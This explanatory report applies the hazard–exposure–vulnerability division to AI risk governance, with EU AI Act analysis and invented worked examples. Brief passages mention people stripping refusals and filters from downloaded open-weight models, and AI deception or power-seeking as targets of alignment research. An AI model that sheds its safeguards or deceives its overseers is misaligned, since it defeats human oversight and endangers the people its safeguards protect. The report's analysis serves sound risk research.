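# Hazard, Exposure and Vulnerability: Dividing AI Risk to Set Governance Priorities

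## What do hazard, exposure and vulnerability mean, and where does the division come from?

Disaster and climate researchers usually divide risk into three parts. A *hazard* is a source of possible harm. *Exposure* means the people, systems and institutions that the hazard can reach, and *vulnerability* means how susceptible they are to harm once it reaches them. A flood in an empty valley puts nobody at risk, and fragile houses are safe from floods that can't reach them. Some researchers now apply this division to artificial intelligence (AI), because governments and companies face a similar choice between restricting what dangerous AI systems can do and strengthening the society that those systems might harm. The terms are much older than their use in AI, and the fields that share them have never fully agreed on what they mean.

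### The parts of an earthquake risk

In an earthquake, the hazard is the shaking. Seismologists express it as the probability that ground motion at a given place will exceed a given strength within a given number of years. Exposure is the people, houses, roads and factories in the area that would shake. Vulnerability is how many of those houses would collapse and how many people would die in them. It depends on building standards, whether they are enforced, and emergency plans.

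In 1970 an earthquake in Peru shook loose part of a mountain, and the debris overwhelmed the city of Yungay and killed about 19,000 people. The Office of the United Nations Disaster Relief Co-ordinator (UNDRO) convened experts in 1979, and their *Report of Expert Group* notes that the town's new site lies on the deposit of an older avalanche. The town therefore remained exposed to avalanches after it moved.

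The 1976 Guatemala earthquake is a classic case of unequal vulnerability. Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues (2003) report in *At Risk* that slum dwellers in Guatemala City and Mayan villagers suffered the highest mortality, while the middle class had sturdier homes on safer sites and recovered more easily. A journalist called it a "class-quake". The safer sites reduced exposure, while the sturdier homes reduced vulnerability. Poverty made both worse. The book contrasts this with Lake Nyos in Cameroon, where a cloud of carbon dioxide rose from the water in 1986 and killed 1,700 people in their sleep, rich and poor alike. Whether people died there depended almost entirely on their exposure.

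Disaster researchers contrast capacity with vulnerability. *Coping capacity* is the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it in the short term, with rescue teams, spare hospital beds or savings. *Adaptive capacity* is the ability to plan for and adjust to a risk over the medium and long term, as when a city hit by an earthquake rewrites its building code and reinforces its schools before the next one. *Resilience* is the broadest of these terms, and the United Nations' definition covers resisting, absorbing, adapting to and recovering from the effects of a hazard.

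A more common definition, which the European Union's AI Act also uses, makes risk the probability of harm combined with its severity. The two approaches can produce the same figure but give an official different information. Suppose a town has 1,000 houses and a 1% chance each year of a strong tremor, which would destroy 30% of them. The severity is 300 houses, so the expected loss is 3 houses a year. If the town doubles in size while a new building code halves the share of houses that would fall, the severity and expected loss stay the same. A chart of probability against severity would show no change, even though exposure has doubled and vulnerability has halved. An official who knows about both changes can see that more building will raise the risk unless the houses become sturdier still.

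The three-part division also has gaps. Describing a hazard, an exposed population and its vulnerabilities does not produce a ranking. Comparing the earthquake with a flood still requires estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Neither the three-part division nor multiplying likelihood by severity distinguishes a few houses collapsing every year from 300 collapsing in one night about once a century, when both average 3 houses a year. The UN terminology calls the first extensive risk and the second intensive risk, but the difference does not show in the yearly average.

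### From expected losses to social causes

The UNDRO meeting, held in Geneva in July 1979, was partly an attempt to resolve inconsistent terminology. In its manuals, UNDRO used "vulnerability" for the product of a hazard's probability and the probability of damage. UNESCO's earthquake programme used "risk" for a similar quantity, and "vulnerability" for the share of value that a given earthquake would destroy.

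The experts proposed common terms. "Natural hazard" would mean the probability of a damaging event in a given area and period. "Vulnerability" would mean the degree of loss it caused, on a scale from 0 (no damage) to 1 (total loss). The people, buildings and economic activity in the area were the "elements at risk", close to what researchers now call exposure. An annex gives the arithmetic, which in slightly simplified notation is:

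Risk = E × ∫ v(x) p(x) dx

Here E is the elements at risk, x is the magnitude of the event, p(x) is the probability density of that magnitude over the period, and v(x) is the share of E that an event of magnitude x would destroy. For earthquakes, the formula weights the damage from a tremor of each possible magnitude by the likelihood of that magnitude, then adds up the results.

In this version the terms are literally multiplied, but hazard and vulnerability are not two separate numbers. A building code that keeps houses standing in moderate tremors lowers v(x) only for moderate x, so it helps little where the danger comes from rare, violent tremors. The experts also acknowledged that information on vulnerability was scarcer and less reliable than information on hazards.

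Social scientists pressed a different point. Blaikie, Cannon and colleagues (1994), in *At Risk*, argued that social conditions turn natural events into disasters, against a habit of blaming nature alone. They traced vulnerability to income, class, ethnicity, gender and political power. In the second edition Wisner and colleagues reserve the word for people; a building may be unsafe, but it is not vulnerable. (The UN definition covers assets and systems too.)

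In *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, an excerpt from the second edition, Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues cite as part of their evidence a consensus that earthquakes, eruptions, floods and cyclones had not become more frequent in recent decades, while great disasters had become more numerous and expensive. If the hazards were constant, something in society must have changed. Better reporting and governments declaring disasters to attract aid could explain some of the rise, but Wisner and colleagues thought the increase was too fast for these to explain all of it. The inference is sound, but it does not separate vulnerability from exposure, because a growing population in hazardous areas would produce much the same trend.

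They also explained why people stay in dangerous places. A rich Californian may live in a landslide-prone canyon for the view, and usually has insurance. A job seeker in Rio de Janeiro lives in a hillside slum because it is the closest available housing to work. After the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City, many working-class residents refused to move to the outskirts. Exposure is often tied to a livelihood, and reducing it can then make it harder for people to earn a living.

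Both strands had entered official policy by March 2015, when governments agreed on the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, a fifteen-year global plan. According to UNDRR, the UN's office for disaster risk reduction, the framework's first priority is to understand risk in terms of vulnerability, capacity and exposure as well as the characteristics of the hazard. The General Assembly adopted the accompanying vocabulary in February 2017, according to UNDRR's *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology*. The vocabulary covers technological hazards, such as factory explosions and dam failures, as well as natural ones. It excludes armed conflict, where disaster planners would have had to consider an intelligent adversary who looks for the weakest target.

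The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gave risk only passing attention in its reports up to 2007, as Viner, Ekstrom and colleagues recount in *Understanding the dynamic nature of risk in climate change assessments*. Those reports defined vulnerability as a function of a system's sensitivity, its adaptive capacity and the climate change it was exposed to, which made hazard and exposure part of vulnerability. The IPCC separated the three in its 2012 special report on extreme events and disasters, and again in its Fifth Assessment of 2013–14. Many later studies still follow the older usage, so "vulnerability" may mean different things in different papers.

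Viner and colleagues mainly criticize assessors for treating hazard, exposure and vulnerability as fixed. They cite work on river flooding in Bangladesh, where economic vulnerability to floods has fallen in recent decades. Projections that account for this decline show risk rising much more slowly than projections that hold vulnerability constant.

### When the response becomes part of the risk

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment (2021–2023) gave a new role to the *response*, meaning the measures people take against a risk. (Disaster agencies use the word more narrowly, for emergency action just before, during and after a disaster.) The IPCC describes responses as affecting hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For example, a government can dam a river to reduce the hazard, clear a flood plain to reduce exposure, or strengthen houses to reduce vulnerability, though it can also carry out any of these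 measures badly.

Responses can also create risks. In *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, their guidance for the assessment's authors, Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020) explain that a measure may fail to achieve its purpose or may do harm elsewhere. For example, bioenergy crops planted to help cut emissions can take land from food. Where the harm is certain, as with the extra electricity that air conditioning uses, they prefer the term "trade-off". They also warn against using "risk" as a synonym for probability. A study that estimates only how often rivers will flood measures the hazard rather than the risk, since damage may fall even while floods become more frequent.

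Under the guidance, hazard, exposure and vulnerability do not generally apply to risks from responses. For example, a new law can make an investor's coal plant lose its value without a storm or drought playing any direct part. Simpson, Mach and colleagues (2021), in *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment*, include such risks by adding response as a fourth determinant. Their reason is practical. An official with an eroding coastline has to consider both the erosion and the chance that voters will reject the plan to deal with it, and assessing the two separately doesn't help. This approach seems better for choosing between policies, but it can lead to double counting, because a building code counts both as a response and as lower vulnerability.

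Simpson and colleagues also object that assessors commonly consider only one driver for each factor, even though real risks interact. Risks *aggregate* when independent drivers coincide, as when a wildfire and an earthquake strike at the same time. They *compound* when drivers or risks affect one another, as heat and drought do. They *cascade* when one risk sets off others, as when drought kills trees, the dead trees raise the danger of wildfire, and fire raises the danger of landslides. The panel adapted this account for a figure in the Sixth Assessment titled *Increasingly complex climate-related risks*.

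The European heatwave of 2018 shows what an assessment misses when it considers only one driver of risk. Railway lines buckled, and an assessor could describe extreme heat as the hazard, the rails' heat tolerance as the vulnerability, and the time they spent in the heat as the exposure. But drought had also lowered the rivers, which restricted the shipping that might have replaced the trains, and a shortage of cooling water shut nuclear power plants. Interactions can also reduce harm. Southern Europe had unusually good rain that year, and its harvests partly made up for losses farther north.

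In Cape Town, the response to the 2015–2018 drought did some of the damage. As the city of four million neared the point where its water might run out, wealthier residents invested in private supplies. This was sensible for each household, but it threatened the city's income from water charges just when the city was considering expensive new sources such as desalination.

Writers often summarise the scheme as Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability. Unless every term has been measured in compatible units, as the 1979 annex assumed, the × sign means only that the factors interact. Wisner and colleagues called their shorter version, R = H × V, a "pseudo-equation". It shows that there is no disaster if either factor is zero. Such formulas don't justify assuming that halving exposure is worth exactly as much as halving vulnerability, or that one factor stays fixed when another changes. For example,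 commercial insurance reduces what a flood costs a household, but Viner and colleagues observe that it can also encourage people to build where they previously would not have.

### Terms from climate policy and AI

Climate *mitigation* means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air, which reduces the hazard. Climate *adaptation* means adjusting society to limit the damage from the climate change that does occur, mostly by reducing exposure and vulnerability. Disaster managers use "mitigation" to mean lessening the impact of a hazardous event, which climate policymakers would usually call adaptation.

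A *general-purpose model* is an AI system that people can use for many tasks, from writing software to answering questions about biology, so a hospital and a criminal may use the same model. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

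A *safeguard* is a measure that a developer takes to keep a model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or checking who its users are. A developer that runs the model itself can maintain and improve these safeguards, but people who have downloaded the weights can remove the refusals and run the model without the filters. This is why the definition of an AI hazard includes both a dangerous capability or behaviour and its availability to those who could cause harm with it.

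## How have researchers applied the division to AI?

An early application of the division to AI came from the study of *existential risks*, threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically limit its future. Researchers in that field mostly studied one hazard at a time, such as an asteroid, a nuclear war or a *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than people. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, thought this overlooked cases in which a fairly ordinary shock ends a civilisation that was already fragile. Later researchers used the division to sort AI safety research, to assess systems under European law, and to explain why quite different systems all seem risky. They disagree about which factors count as hazard, exposure or vulnerability, which makes their results hard for officials to combine.

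### Existential risk beyond sudden extinction

Liu and colleagues define a hazard as an external source of peril, a vulnerability as a weakness in human social, political, economic or legal systems, and exposure as the interface where the two meet. They sort vulnerabilities and exposures by how people come to have them. Some are part of being human and living on Earth, such as the need for air. Others come from omission (nobody has deployed a defence against asteroids), negligence (almost universally used computer chips contain security flaws) or intention (an intelligence service keeps a flaw in critical software secret, hoping to use it against a rival). Law can do a good deal about a government's decision to keep such a secret, though it cannot change people's need for air.

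Their examples of AI risk go well beyond superintelligence. AI-assisted surveillance might help catch someone engineering a pandemic. It could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or weaken deterrence by revealing nuclear weapons that a country had thought safe from attack. Job losses and automated propaganda could damage international relations until governments could no longer cooperate against other dangers. A government that addressed only things that could kill everyone directly would miss these risks and might achieve only "symbolic" safety.

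Liu and colleagues make an exception for hazards so large that exposure and vulnerability make no difference, such as a physics experiment that leaves this part of space uninhabitable. The exception is important for AI because anyone who expects a superintelligence to overcome every defence will put it in the same class and see little point in working on exposure or vulnerability.

Liu and colleagues place AI under all three factors. They include it among the technologies that create existential hazards, list "apocalyptic" AI among the vulnerabilities that people maintain on purpose, and put AI beside nuclear power and synthetic biology as an exposure that societies created while pursuing something else. They class centralised electricity grids as a vulnerability but suggest that energy markets and the internet may be exposures. Each choice is defensible on its own, but someone using the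 scheme would have trouble classifying a new AI system.

### Matching safety research to the three factors

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is written for machine-learning researchers, who often work on a narrow technical problem and need to explain how solving it would make anyone safer. It uses the formula Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability and illustrates it with a data leak. A company can hire more trustworthy contractors (lower hazard), keep contractors out of the rooms that hold sensitive data (lower exposure), or encrypt the data so a thief can't read it (lower vulnerability). A longer version of the formula also includes the ability to cope with an accident.

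They then match areas of AI safety research to the factors. *Alignment* research, which tries to make AI systems less prone to behaviour such as deception or seeking power, reduces the hazard. *Monitoring* research, which they match to exposure, looks for malicious use, hidden functions and unexpected goals. *Robustness* research, which they match to vulnerability, helps systems withstand attackers and unusual situations. *Systemic safety* covers problems around the model, such as malicious applications and poor collective reasoning, and relates to all three factors.

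Hendrycks and Mazeika's match between alignment and hazard is easy to accept, but their match between monitoring and exposure is looser. In their main example, a detector picks up unusual behaviour before a system drifts into a more hazardous state. This limits an operator's exposure, as they write, but stopping the drift also keeps the hazard from growing.

Robustness also raises the question of whose vulnerability it reduces. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons, and the refusals hold up when users try to trick it. On Hendrycks and Mazeika's scheme, the chatbot has become less vulnerable. Society is as fragile as before, but fewer people can get at a dangerous capability. If availability is part of the hazard, robust refusals reduce the hazard. Both descriptions are correct, but scores for the chatbot's robustness and a hospital's readiness would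 then both be called "vulnerability" while measuring different things.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn against requiring every project to prevent one particular failure. Competition between developers, a weak safety culture and operators who have learned to ignore alarms can all contribute to an accident, even if none is the sole cause. Work on these problems can reduce risk even when nobody can trace the benefit to one factor.

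### Risk under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets obligations according to the risk a system poses. It bans some uses, imposes requirements on *high-risk* systems, and mostly leaves the rest alone. An annex lists uses that are high-risk by default, in fields such as education, employment and law enforcement. In assessing risk, the Act considers harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and equality, as well as to health and safety.

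In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) criticised the draft Act for assigning risk to a system largely by its field of application. Two systems in the same field may differ greatly in how reliable they are, whom they affect and what protections those people have. They argued that rules that ignore these differences will be too strict for some systems and too lenient for others. Under their alternative, the same system could fall into any of the Act's categories, depending on the circumstances of its use.

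They build each set of circumstances, or scenario, from the IPCC's three factors and the fourth that Simpson and colleagues added, response. Each factor has its own drivers:

- **Hazard:** opaque models, biased data, interaction with other devices, and mistakes in coding or supervision.
- **Exposure:** goods and the environment, but mainly rights and values, such as health, asylum, education and equality.
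- **Vulnerability:** income, education, gender, ethnicity, health and age, as well as a lack of supervisory bodies, procedures or policies.
- **Response:** existing safeguards, including the EU's data protection law.

The drivers interact. For example, a system that diagnoses skin cancer may misdiagnose some patients because of biased data, and outdated liability law may leave it unclear who is responsible. Together, these problems leave the patients worse off than either would alone.

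The list's exposure drivers identify which rights are at stake, but not how many people are affected. A recruitment tool that screens 200 applicants would threaten the same rights as one that screens 20 million. The list also treats a missing supervisory body as a vulnerability and an existing one as a response, so an assessor could easily count the same fact twice.

Novelli and colleagues then ask whether the Act's measures are proportionate, using a test from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. A measure that harms one value must promote another (*suitability*). No alternative should promote that value equally well while doing less harm (*necessity*). Finally, the greater the harm to one value, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. A simplified version of Alexy's *weight formula* turns this last comparison into a number:

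Concrete weight = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

Here I is how severely the measures interfere with the value the AI system serves, such as public safety. C is how important it is, in the scenario, to protect a competing value such as privacy. Wx and Wy are the weights of the two values in the abstract. Novelli and colleagues set I at 1 for minimal risk, 2 for limited risk, 4 for high risk and 16 for an outright ban. C takes the same four values, from light to major. They suggest a category is proportionate if the result lies between 1 and 4.

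In one example, the police want to improve public safety with software that sorts people by sensitive traits, using images of their bodies. If public safety and privacy have equal abstract weight, Wx and Wy cancel out. When the threat to privacy is moderate (2), the high-risk category gives 4/2 = 2 and is appropriate. But if people can't avoid the cameras and no outside body checks the results, protecting privacy becomes a major concern (16). The high-risk category then gives 4/16 = 0.25, which suggests that its requirements are too weak. A ban gives 16/16 = 1, just inside the acceptable range.

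The calculation makes an official state the trade-off openly, but the result is sensitive to small changes in rating. Moving one step on the scale, from severe (4) to major (16), divides the result by four, which is the full width of the acceptable range. The facts about hazard, vulnerability and response also enter mainly through C, which reduces the detail in the scenario to a choice among four numbers. The paper's worked examples use an 8, which isn't on the scale. Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can fix binding numerical values for rights in advance. Their list of drivers is probably more useful than the arithmetic.

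The final Act partly addresses their complaint about fields of application. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, explain that a company can take a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system poses no significant risk in practice. The European Commission must assess the risk of a use before adding it to the list. Companies must also assess and manage the risks of systems that stay in the class. But Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk, from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its 2025 guidelines.

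The Act's definition allows probability and severity to be estimated from hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Ferrigno, Rotolo, Novelli and colleagues (2025) do this in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*. In their version, the likelihood of harm depends on the hazard drivers and on how well existing responses counteract them. Severity depends on how intense the hazard is, what is exposed and how vulnerable it is. For a system that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, the hazard includes poor training data, the exposure includes equality and the right to a defence, and the vulnerability includes poverty and ethnicity.

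Ferrigno and colleagues also describe an assessment that the Act requires of public bodies and some companies before they use a high-risk system. The assessment must cover the people the system will affect, the specific harms likely to reach them, the human oversight, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. These requirements roughly correspond to exposure, hazard and response, though the Act uses different terms. Ferrigno and colleagues use the term exposure inconsistently, however. It consists of legal principles in the example of the offenders, but in their account of severity the exposed asset is the AI system and its applications.

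Some uses of "probability" leave out exposure. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the probability depends on which event an assessor chooses. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of harming someone in any one conversation, and holds 10 million conversations a year. The probability of harm in a single conversation is 0.0001%, but the probability of at least one harm during the year is nearly 100%. A company that reports only the first figure ignores the scale of use. Gasiola and colleagues call such convenient choices "risk hacking". A company might also collect little data about harm and then report that it has observed none.

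This concern applies directly to the proposal by Novelli and colleagues to let companies use scenarios to challenge a classification. The more drivers a method has, the more opportunities a company has to make favourable assumptions. Novelli and colleagues would limit this by having the Commission set the key drivers and abstract weights. That would help, but somebody would still have to judge each scenario.

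The two groups differ most over banned uses. Novelli and colleagues would let companies challenge those classifications too. Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as putting severity first, so a grave enough harm can justify a ban even if it is unlikely. They do recognise exceptions based on a system's purpose. For instance, the Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions but permits them for medical or safety reasons. The main question is whether some intrusions on people's rights are so serious that low exposure or low vulnerability shouldn't excuse them. For uses that the Act already bans, the severity-first reading seems closer to the law. Scenarios are more useful for the listed high-risk uses, where companies already have to show that the risk is not significant.

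### Systems that are risky for different reasons

In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) use the division to locate the source of a risk and decide where to intervene. Their companion chapter, *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (2024), sorts AI systems by the factor that contributes most to their risk.

Hazard is the main component of risk where a malfunction is dangerous in itself. Researchers' examples include systems that control road traffic or the supply of water, gas and electricity, and systems that courts use to predict reoffending. Exposure is the main component for *recommender systems*, which choose the posts, videos or products that people see online. One recommendation may do little harm to one person, but the largest platforms each have more than 45 million users a month in the EU alone. Vulnerability is the main component when users are easily harmed,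 as with robots that help care for elderly people or teach children.

The classification gives officials a first idea of what to change. If a care robot is risky mainly because its users are frail, having a nurse check on them may reduce the risk more than making the robot slightly more reliable. Recommender systems also show why testing a system on one user at a time can miss most of the risk.

But the groups overlap more than they seem to. Zanotti and colleagues write that the hazard of a traffic-control system seems enough to make it high-risk, whatever the exposure and vulnerability. The same system would endanger nobody on a closed test track with no people, however, so much of its danger on public roads comes from exposure, because many people depend on it there. General-purpose models are even harder to place, since one model can support a traffic system, a recommender and a care robot,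 and Zanotti and colleagues accept that its possible uses and harms may be too uncertain to quantify. Schiaffonati (2026) still presented the division as a general framework for AI in *AI-related Risks*, a talk in Vienna.

### The same fact under different names

Researchers disagree most visibly about how to classify a model's wide reach. Zanotti and colleagues classify it as exposure, while *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a source of vulnerability. That paper studies companies that deploy *AI agents*, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence, and includes "deployment reach" among its indicators of vulnerability. Its reason is that the diffusion of a technology increases society's exposure to its risks, so it uses exposure to explain vulnerability.

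The choice makes sense because they adapted their categories from a scheme for whole countries that Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) designed in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. That scheme measures vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. It has no separate heading for exposure, so anything about reach has to go under another heading. Gandhi and colleagues wanted to minimize overlap between their concepts, and they largely succeed within their own scheme, but problems arise when someone combines it with another one.

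Bernardi and colleagues (2024), who study how societies can adapt to AI, treat the spread of a model as part of the diffusion of its capabilities, and they take that diffusion as a given to which societies adapt. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that the use of a few models across many sectors creates "shared vulnerabilities", because a fault in one model can affect every application that depends on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) presents a division common in national security, into threat, vulnerability and consequence, which also has no separate term for exposure.

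In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how vulnerable different sectors and groups are to 24 AI risks. The survey treated exposure as part of vulnerability. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that exposure meant the extent to which an organisation's people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it. The other part, sensitivity, meant how much harm the organisation would suffer if the hazard materialised. The IPCC's usage before 2012 was similar.

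The combined definition limits what later researchers can learn from the ratings. *Unmitigated?* (2026) uses the ratings to study whether the world's largest companies acknowledge AI risks. Among the top 100, companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts had rated their sector as more vulnerable to it. The probability rose by 7.4 percentage points for each point on the five-point scale (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 10.8). This result has at least two explanations. Companies may acknowledge risks because they use a lot of AI, or because an AI failure would hurt them badly. A regulator would want to know which, since a company that uses little AI but would be badly hurt by other people's use of it may be the one that needs a warning.

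Mixed definitions can also distort a policymaker's ranking. If an official scores exposure by a product's number of users and takes its vulnerability score from an index that already includes reach, popularity counts twice. Popular products will then look worse than they should compared with dangerous but rarely used ones.

How officials classify a problem can also affect which remedy they choose. If most of a country's banks use the same model to detect fraud, an official who sees this as exposure may try to limit how many banks rely on it. Another who sees it as vulnerability may require each bank to keep a manual alternative. A third, who takes the model's spread as given, won't consider limiting it. If separate teams in a ministry handle restrictions on AI and adaptation to it, each may assume that the problem belongs to the other.

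### A rule for sorting the facts

No definition here is uniquely correct, so consistency matters more than the particular choice. From here on, this report takes one way harm could happen at a time and classifies each fact by its role in that scenario. Hazard covers what the AI system does and who can get it, exposure covers whom the harm can reach, and vulnerability covers how badly they would suffer. The table applies this rule to two invented cases and keeps coping capacity separate.

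| | Criminals attack hospitals with an open-weight model | A medical assistant recommends wrong doses |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** | The model can find and exploit software flaws, and criminals can download it | The assistant makes dosing errors |
| **Exposure** | Hospitals whose computers the attackers can reach, whether or not they use AI | Patients at hospitals that use the assistant |
| **Vulnerability** | Unrepaired software flaws, and networks that let an intruder move freely | Frail patients, and no pharmacist to check the dose |
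| **Coping capacity** | Staff can work on paper and restore records from backups | Staff can treat an overdose and switch to another method |

The two cases show why "reach" doesn't always belong to the same component of risk. The number of hospitals that use AI determines the exposure to dosing errors, but it is little help in identifying which hospitals criminals can attack. Downloads of the open-weight model increase the hazard when they give criminals access to it. If a hospital's own security team downloads the model, however, they might use it to repair flaws, which would lower vulnerability.

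An assessor should count the effect of a response only once. If a law makes pharmacists check every dose, the law is the response and the lower vulnerability is its effect. A chatbot's robust refusals are a response that lowers the hazard, because they keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it. The deployment reach that Simons and colleagues measure has to be split into the number of organisations using an agent, which is exposure to its failures, and their inability to work without it, which is vulnerability.

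## Does the formula show where effort should go?

The formula can't show officials which factor of an AI risk deserves the most effort, even if they have numbers for all three. It multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability, so halving any one of them halves the risk. The choice depends on what each measure costs, how far it can lower its factor, and how long the effect lasts. Some critics doubt that multiplying the factors makes sense at all, particularly when an intelligent attacker causes the harm or when the harm is permanent.

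### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. Criminals use an AI model to attack hospitals and other sites. They run 10 campaigns a year, which is the hazard. Each campaign reaches the same 1,000 sites, which is the exposure. The defences fail at 2% of the sites in each campaign, and each failure costs $5 million. Together, the failure rate and the cost measure vulnerability. The expected loss is:

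10 × 1,000 × 0.02 × $5 million = $1,000 million a year

Halving the number of campaigns, the number of reachable sites, the failure rate or the cost of each failure would bring the loss down to $500 million, so comparing equal percentage cuts doesn't show where effort should go. Comparing single units doesn't show it either. Preventing one campaign saves $100 million and taking one site out of reach saves $1 million, but stopping a campaign may be more than a hundred times as hard as disconnecting a site.

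Suppose a government is choosing between two measures for the next three years. Without either, it expects to lose $3,000 million, or $500 million every six months. Restricting access to the AI model cuts the number of campaigns by 60%, but only for the six months it takes criminals to obtain a similar model (the real delay could be shorter or longer). This saves 60% of $500 million, or $300 million. Alternatively, the government can pay sites to patch their software, which means repairing its known flaws. Patching has no effect for six months, then cuts the failure rate by 30% for the remaining two and a half years. This saves 30% of $2,500 million, or $750 million. Patching saves more because its effect, though half as large, lasts five times as long.

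The ranking changes with how far ahead the government looks:

| Period | Saved by the restriction | Saved by patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $300 million | $150 million |
| 18 months | $300 million | $300 million |
| 3 years | $300 million | $750 million |

The restriction would have to last 15 months to save as much as patching does over three years. Costs could also reverse the ranking. If the restriction costs $50 million and patching costs $600 million, the restriction yields a net gain of $250 million over three years and patching yields $150 million. The formula does not include timing or cost.

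### Measures that weaken or strengthen each other

In the example, the restriction ends just as patching takes effect, so a government that did both would save the full $1,050 million. If they ran at the same time, a 60% cut in campaigns and a 30% cut in the failure rate would leave 28% of the loss (0.4 × 0.7). The combined cut would be 72%, less than the 90% sum of the two cuts.

Each measure therefore saves less money when the other is in place. Patching saves $300 million a year on its own but only $120 million alongside the restriction, because fewer attacks are left for it to stop. Economists call such measures *substitutes*. Economic models of climate policy include a similar effect, since cutting emissions leaves less damage for adaptation to prevent. If patching cost $200 million a year, it would be worth paying for on its own but not while the restriction was in place.

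The restriction and patching can also be *complements*, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. Suppose criminals with the AI model find new flaws almost as fast as the sites repair old ones, so that patching alone cuts the failure rate by only 10%. Six months with fewer attacks would let the sites catch up and reach the full 30%. Over three years, the restriction alone would then save $300 million and patching alone $250 million, but the two together would still save $1,050 million. The restriction is therefore worth $800 million to a government that is ready to patch, but only $300 million to one that won't use the six months to do so.

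Whether restriction and defence are substitutes or complements therefore matters at least as much as the size of any one factor. To find out, an official has to examine how each measure works, especially whether one needs time or access that the other provides.

### Factors that move together

The example treats each factor as if it had one value everywhere. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised a similar formula that US agencies used to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. He objected, among other things, that the formula does not adjust for correlations between its components.

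Suppose the 1,000 sites in the invented example fall into two groups of 500. Sites in one group face 18 campaigns a year each and sites in the other face 2, while the failure rate is 3.5% in one group and 0.5% in the other. The averages are still 10 campaigns and 2%. If criminals mostly attack the weak sites, there are 320 failures a year and the loss is $1,600 million. If they mostly attack the strong sites, there are 80 failures and the loss is $400 million. The formula gives $1,000 million in both cases, so ranking by it could put this danger below a less costly one.

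An official can deal with that problem by applying the formula to each group separately, if somebody knows which sites criminals prefer. Factors that change one another are harder to deal with. Suppose organisations connect new AI tools to their networks, which raises the number of reachable sites from 1,000 to 1,500. The same tools help the organisations find and repair flaws, which lowers the failure rate from 2% to 1.2%. The loss falls to $900 million, even though exposure has grown by half. An official who assumed a constant failure rate would have predicted a loss of $1,500 million, and might have tried to stop organisations from adopting tools that were making them safer.

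The best reply is that the formula describes one situation at a time, so it still gives the right answer if an official recalculates every factor after each change. Current practice falls short of this. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found that most current models of AI risk assume, with little justification, that their parameters are independent. They also point out that the work of checking grows quickly. Five parameters have 10 pairs that might be related, and ten parameters have 45. Hazard, exposure and vulnerability form only three pairs, which is an advantage of such a coarse division.

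Adding the parts of a risk instead of multiplying them doesn't avoid the problem. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide an AI system's risk into amounts due to its data, hardware and models, and add them up. Addition suits separate sources of harm, any of which could cause harm by itself, while multiplication suits conditions that must all hold before harm occurs. But Banerjee and Raju state that their three components may interact, and that they use the sum to allocate risk, not to claim that the causes are independent.

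### Attackers who change targets

Attackers, unlike earthquakes, can study the defences and go elsewhere. Suppose the government in the invented example pays for patching at only 500 of the 1,000 sites, which halves the failure rate there to 1%. If criminals keep attacking every site equally, the loss falls from $1,000 million to $750 million. If they aim all their attempts at the other 500 sites, they attack each of those twice as often, and the loss returns to $1,000 million, all of it at the unpatched sites.

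Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, construct a case in which a defender with accurate probabilities still makes the wrong choice. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, reducing deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly for both, reducing deaths from either to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose plan B because it is more likely to work, and so recommends preparing heavily for B.

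But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. The attacker uses B if it will, which has a 60% chance, and otherwise turns to plan A. Preparing heavily for B then saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000). Preparing lightly for both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000), because it also helps when the attacker switches to A. The conventional analysis went wrong because it used what the defender knew, while the attacker would choose a target based on what the attacker learned.

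This is a thought experiment, and it doesn't show how often real attackers switch. It also doesn't cover accidents, such as an AI medical assistant recommending wrong doses, because nobody is choosing the target. But for deliberate attacks, it is a strong objection to using fixed numbers. Even an attacker who stays with one target can learn from failure. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give the example of a criminal whose first hundred fraudulent emails fail and who uses those failures to improve the next one. A model that gives every attempt the same chance of success will underestimate the risk.

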